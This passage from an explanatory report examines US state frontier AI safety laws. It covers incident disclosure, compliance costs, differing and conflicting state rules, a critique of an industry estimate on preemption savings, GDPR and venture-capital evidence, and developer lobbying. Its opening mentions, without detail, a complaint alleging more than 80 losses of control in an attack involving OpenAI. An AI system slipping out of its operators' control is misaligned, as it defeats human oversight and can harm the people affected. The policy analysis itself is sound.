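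Most of what the public knows about the July attack comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. Mission Local reports that the company limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. It also reports that they agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked. Bonta's complaint has already added the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and a trial would probably add more information, since court records are public unless a judge seals them.

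A state could adopt a compromise like the one in American aviation, where pilots can report near misses in confidence, but the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings after a serious accident and names the airline. The state could keep technical details secret but name the developer and the kind of incident once the company had fixed the weakness.

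## Effects on innovation and the cost of differing state rules

Critics of the frontier laws often predict that they will slow innovation. That prediction combines several costs, and different companies would pay them.

| Cost | What it consists of | Who would bear it under the frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Direct compliance | Writing documents, filing reports, paying auditors and state fees | Mainly large frontier developers; smaller ones owe a basic report and incident reports |
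| Duplication | Repeating similar work for each state | The same companies, mostly from January 2027 |
| Delay or abandonment | Releasing a model late, withholding it from a state, or giving it up | The developer, and everyone who would have used the model |
| Moving or never starting | Leaving a state, or deciding not to found a frontier developer | Well-funded newcomers, their investors, and the state's workers and budget |

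A start-up that builds a legal research tool on Anthropic's Claude has no duties under these laws, though it could lose money if Anthropic released a model late or raised prices to cover compliance costs. At the December 1 panel on preemption, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state, as Keith reports. He may be right about rules for chatbots or hiring software, which small companies must follow. But the most expensive duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

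The laws impose no waiting period. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, and no official has to approve either one. The most likely cause of delay is a promise in the developer's own framework, such as two weeks of outside testing. Moving its headquarters would not help an established developer much, because its duties do not depend on where it is based. A founder who has not yet started a company may worry more about the duties legislators will add once her company is large than about today's duties.

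### What the official estimates cover

California's official estimates for SB 53 cover only the state's own spending. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff positions and outside consultants. Planning the public computing cluster, CalCompute, would cost another $2.5 million.

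Those figures are out of date because the bill at that stage still required audits and directed incident reports to the attorney general. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the same figures for the final version, which had dropped the audits and moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

A much stricter proposal would cost the state more. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create an AI safety commission that could delay increases in a model's capabilities. It expected the initiative to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties on companies. The office called it "uncertain" whether companies would change their research or investment plans in response.

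No comparable official estimate appears to exist for New York or Illinois. The RAISE Act, as posted on the New York State Senate website, makes large developers pay the state's "direct and indirect costs" of administering it. In a hypothetical case where ten companies split costs of $5 million a year equally, each would pay $500,000 a year.

An estimate for an older law gives a very rough idea of what companies might spend on compliance. Economists who assessed California's consumer privacy law for the attorney general in 2019 assumed that a company with more than 500 employees would spend about $2 million to start complying. That is 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large, and about 0.004 percent for Anthropic at its May 2026 revenue rate. A cost ten times as high would be 4 percent of the smaller developer's revenue and about 0.04 percent of Anthropic's.

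Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This is plausible for the required documents, since a developer can meet the transparency requirement with the system card it would have published anyway. But a legal duty is more burdensome than a voluntary practice, because lawyers have to review the documents and the company cannot drop the practice when it is busy. The Illinois audit adds more to what companies already do, and early audits could be expensive because few people have expertise in frontier model safety and many of them work for the developers.

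### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

State rules can differ without conflicting; they conflict only if obeying one means breaking another. The three states set different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, but a company that reports to all three within 72 hours meets every deadline. The separate 24-hour deadline for warning of imminent danger is the same in all three. If one state required developers to remove dangerous biology from their training data and another forbade it, a developer would have to train two models or leave one of the states.

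In Schruers's example from online safety, some laws require a company to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or retaining the personal information it could use to do so. Whether these laws conflict depends on their details. A site could obey both by checking a driver's license and deleting the image immediately. If one state required the site to keep proof of every check and another prohibited keeping it, the site could still comply by using a different procedure for users in each state, at some expense. A developer could not comply state by state if the contradictory requirements applied to the first stage of training.

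The three frontier laws don't appear to conflict. New York requires more detail in the safety framework than California and Illinois do, so a company can publish one framework that meets New York's requirements and use it in all three states. Illinois requires some information in a machine-readable format, which a company can provide in an additional file. A conflict could arise if one state required a company to publish something that another made confidential, but New York lets developers redact documents "to comply with any federal or state law".

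DIGIT, New York's oversight office, may consider requiring developers to publish more information, including information about an incident after it happens. The act lets developers redact documents they publish under its transparency section, so a new publication rule might need its own exception for redactions, which the office could easily write.

Law firms describe the current state rules in opposite ways. Skadden wrote that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states had effectively created a national compliance standard. Both descriptions are fair, because a developer can follow one set of safety practices but has to file several sets of forms.

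Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC said at the December 1 panel that ordinary conflict preemption could settle direct clashes between state and federal law. It would not settle a clash between two state laws that both went beyond the federal one. Congress would have to choose between them, or a court would have to find that one violated the dormant Commerce Clause.

### The $600 billion estimate

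In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to the business news site CFO Dive.

Wagener attributes $39 billion of the savings to cheaper government contracts. He projects that the government will spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He takes from CCIA's own research a finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and he supposes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent:

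15% × 20% × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

He offers no evidence for the 20 percent. The arithmetic also works only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI, far more than a 20 percent increase in current users. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) cites a survey in which about 26 percent of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. Increasing that number by 20 percent would add about five workers per 100 and reduce the saving to roughly $10 billion. The government would save that much only if contractors passed on the whole saving.

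The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Arnon, who works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener spreads that gain over ten years and assumes that the government collects 17.3 percent of it. For 2035, the calculation is:

$659 billion × 17.3% ≈ $114 billion

Wagener's serious error is to treat Arnon's 1.5 percent as the effect of federal preemption. The figure is the difference between an economy with AI and one without it, so Wagener in effect assumes that Americans would get nothing from AI if the states kept their laws.

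To estimate the effect of preemption, Wagener would need to know how much of AI's contribution state laws would prevent. Preemption would bring in about $28 billion in tax revenue if they prevented 5 percent of it, but less than $6 billion if they prevented 1 percent. He gives reasons why state laws might slow adoption, such as the time companies spend on state-specific features and the insurance costs that lawsuits create, but he does not estimate the share.

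His result also fits badly with other forecasts. In a very preliminary estimate, Arnon projected that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, much less than Wagener attributes to preemption alone. The Congressional Budget Office, whose forecasts generally assume that current law continues, already expects AI to raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points, according to the think tank Third Way.

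Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. It used similar reasoning, with a higher figure for worker productivity and a much lower one for economic growth. The total later more than doubled, mainly because Wagener raised the growth figure. He did not measure the effect of any state law in either version.

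### What bill counts leave out

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using a list last updated on July 10 of that year. The 131 include none of the three frontier laws, which governors had not yet signed. Texas, Utah and North Dakota, which have no frontier laws, enacted 32 of the 131. Most of the bills had not become law and so imposed no costs. The counts are evidence that legislators are interested in AI, and a company that sells many AI products may need to follow many of the enacted laws. But only three states regulate frontier safety.

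Other industry estimates concern different duties. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs by 2030 under its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The Chamber estimated that applying the law's requirements nationwide would eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing small businesses' investment in AI. Colorado has less than 2 percent of the country's population, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless they count very different effects. Colorado has since replaced the law, and small businesses do not train frontier models.

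### Evidence from privacy law

Researchers have better evidence on Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the European Union and the United States before and after that date. Relative to American deals, the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The comparison assumes that the two markets would have followed similar trends without the GDPR. It also covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

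In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. They argued that the missing apps included some that people would have valued, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. The study's weakness is that it has no clean comparison group of apps unaffected by GDPR, because most apps are available worldwide.

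Both studies are good reasons to take the costs of regulation seriously, but their numbers do not apply to the frontier laws. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student who writes an app alone. It restricts the data that many products depend on, and its fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue, which for Anthropic would be almost $1.9 billion. The frontier laws cover very few companies, mostly do not restrict their products, and set much lower fines. The studies would be more relevant if states extended the laws to small developers or regulated training data.

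The GDPR studies also provide little evidence about the cost of differing state rules, because the GDPR replaced many differing national rules with one. The estimate usually cited for that cost comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. It projected in 2022 that privacy laws in all fifty states could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. This estimate is also for laws that cover a large part of the economy.

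### Venture capital in California

California companies had raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026 by late August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026). The figure covers all sectors, though 86 percent of the money went to AI companies. The article puts California's national share at around 90 percent, but it also says the state raised three times as much as all the others combined, which would be about 75 percent. Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* gives the ratio as more than three to one, so the share was probably somewhat above 75 percent. The closest figure for AI alone is from 2025, when California companies took 80 percent of AI start-up funding, according to CryptoRank.

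These numbers are evidence against the prediction that SB 53 would quickly drive investors out of California, but they don't show that the law was harmless. California's share of venture dollars was already rising before the law took effect, from 46.9 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2025, according to figures in Axios (2026). Its share of the number of deals stayed near 30 percent throughout, because investors were putting very large sums into a few companies that happened to be there. OpenAI and Anthropic raised more than $217 billion of the 2026 total, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja. Without those two companies, California's share would be roughly 55 percent.

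A state's share of investment can also stay the same while the total falls. Suppose investors would have put $600 billion into American start-ups without any frontier laws, and the laws cut this to $500 billion. If California's share were 75 percent in both cases, the state would look as dominant as ever, but its companies would have received $75 billion less. This could realistically happen because the frontier laws also apply to developers based elsewhere, so investors have little reason to prefer a developer in another state.

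Very early investment is a better measure of whether people are starting companies. California start-ups raised $1.5 billion in pre-seed funding, usually a company's first outside money, in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted*). New York's share fell more than any other state's. The RAISE Act is an unlikely cause, because it was not yet in force and hardly any company at that stage could afford to train a frontier model.

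### Whether safety rules help innovation

Supporters argue that the frontier laws could increase innovation by making people more willing to trust AI. A hospital that buys access to a model cannot easily tell whether its developer is careful. George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to explain this general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, and owners of good cars may stop selling. Required disclosure could let a careful developer prove that its product is better.

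There is evidence that disclosure can work this way in finance. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules for listed companies to many companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), found that shares in the most affected companies outperformed comparable listed shares by 11.5 to 22.1 percent from when the rules were proposed until they took effect. Investors apparently thought the information was worth more than it cost.

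That result applies to AI no better than the privacy studies do. Investors could compare financial accounts because accountants had common standards, whereas each AI developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. Only Illinois will require an audit. The hospital may also care mainly about privacy and wrong diagnoses, which a framework for catastrophic risk barely addresses. Supporters of the claim about trust would need to show that customers bought more because of a published framework, and so far they have little evidence of this.

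The other argument is that rules can stop developers from cutting safety to compete. Suppose two developers would each earn $100 million if both tested a model for two weeks. If one skips the tests, it releases first and takes $20 million from the other, so each has a reason to skip them whatever the other does. If both skip, each still earns $100 million, but the public faces more danger. A rule requiring both to test would put neither at a disadvantage to the other.

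Current laws contain no such rule, because they require each company to run only the tests it has promised. A company can also write an exception into its framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Publishing the frameworks may still restrain companies, because customers and employees can see which ones have lowered their standards.

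Disclosure could even make a race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which teams compete to develop a powerful AI and can gain speed by taking less care. The danger in this model rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Transparency reports might have that effect if they reveal an AI's capabilities, but should not if they describe only safeguards. The result is theoretical, and developers already learn a good deal about one another by using each other's products.

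### What developers say and what they lobby for

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the prediction. By 2026 OpenAI was endorsing Illinois's SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring. The two positions are compatible, since SB 1047 would have created liability for severe harm, while SB 315 mostly requires disclosure and audits. But OpenAI's president also backed the political committee that targeted a sponsor of the RAISE Act, so the company's endorsement doesn't fully reflect what its leaders want.

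Other companies have mostly left the argument to trade groups. CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53, and Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". Schruers says that preemption "for its own sake" is not the goal. A good test is whether CCIA will support a national law with serious duties. It was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July, though that doesn't show that it opposes the act. A group's position also doesn't prove that each member agrees with it.

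In New York, the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta helped found, campaigned against the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, warning that it would limit access to American models and slow the growth of AI jobs and investment. Senator Gounardes's office claimed in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025) that large technology companies had spent millions lobbying on the bill. The final act dropped the earlier version's ban on release, which would have been the most direct threat to access. If developers still withhold models from New Yorkers after January 1, 2027, the coalition's warning will be more credible than it is now.

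### What data would measure the effect

Researchers could measure each cost separately:

- **Compliance and duplication:** staff hours, legal fees and audit fees for each state, recorded before and after January 2027. DIGIT could collect these from companies and publish only the totals.
- **Delay:** the number of days between the end of training and release, and the dates on which each model became available in different states and in Canada.
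- **Avoidance:** an unusual number of training runs that stop just below 10^26 operations, or of companies with revenue just below $500 million. The first would require computing figures that no state makes developers publish.
- **Moving and starting:** new frontier developers and changes of headquarters, along with total investment in the United States and in comparable countries.
- **Trust and racing:** time spent on safety testing before each release, and contracts or insurance prices that depend on a developer's published framework.

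The laws start at different times, which makes their effects slightly easier to separate. A change in release dates that appeared in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, would be easier to connect to the audits than a gradual change since 2026. But there are perhaps only a dozen large developers, so one company's failed training run could shift the averages. Researchers would probably learn more from detailed histories of individual releases, including who delayed them and why, than from the statistics.
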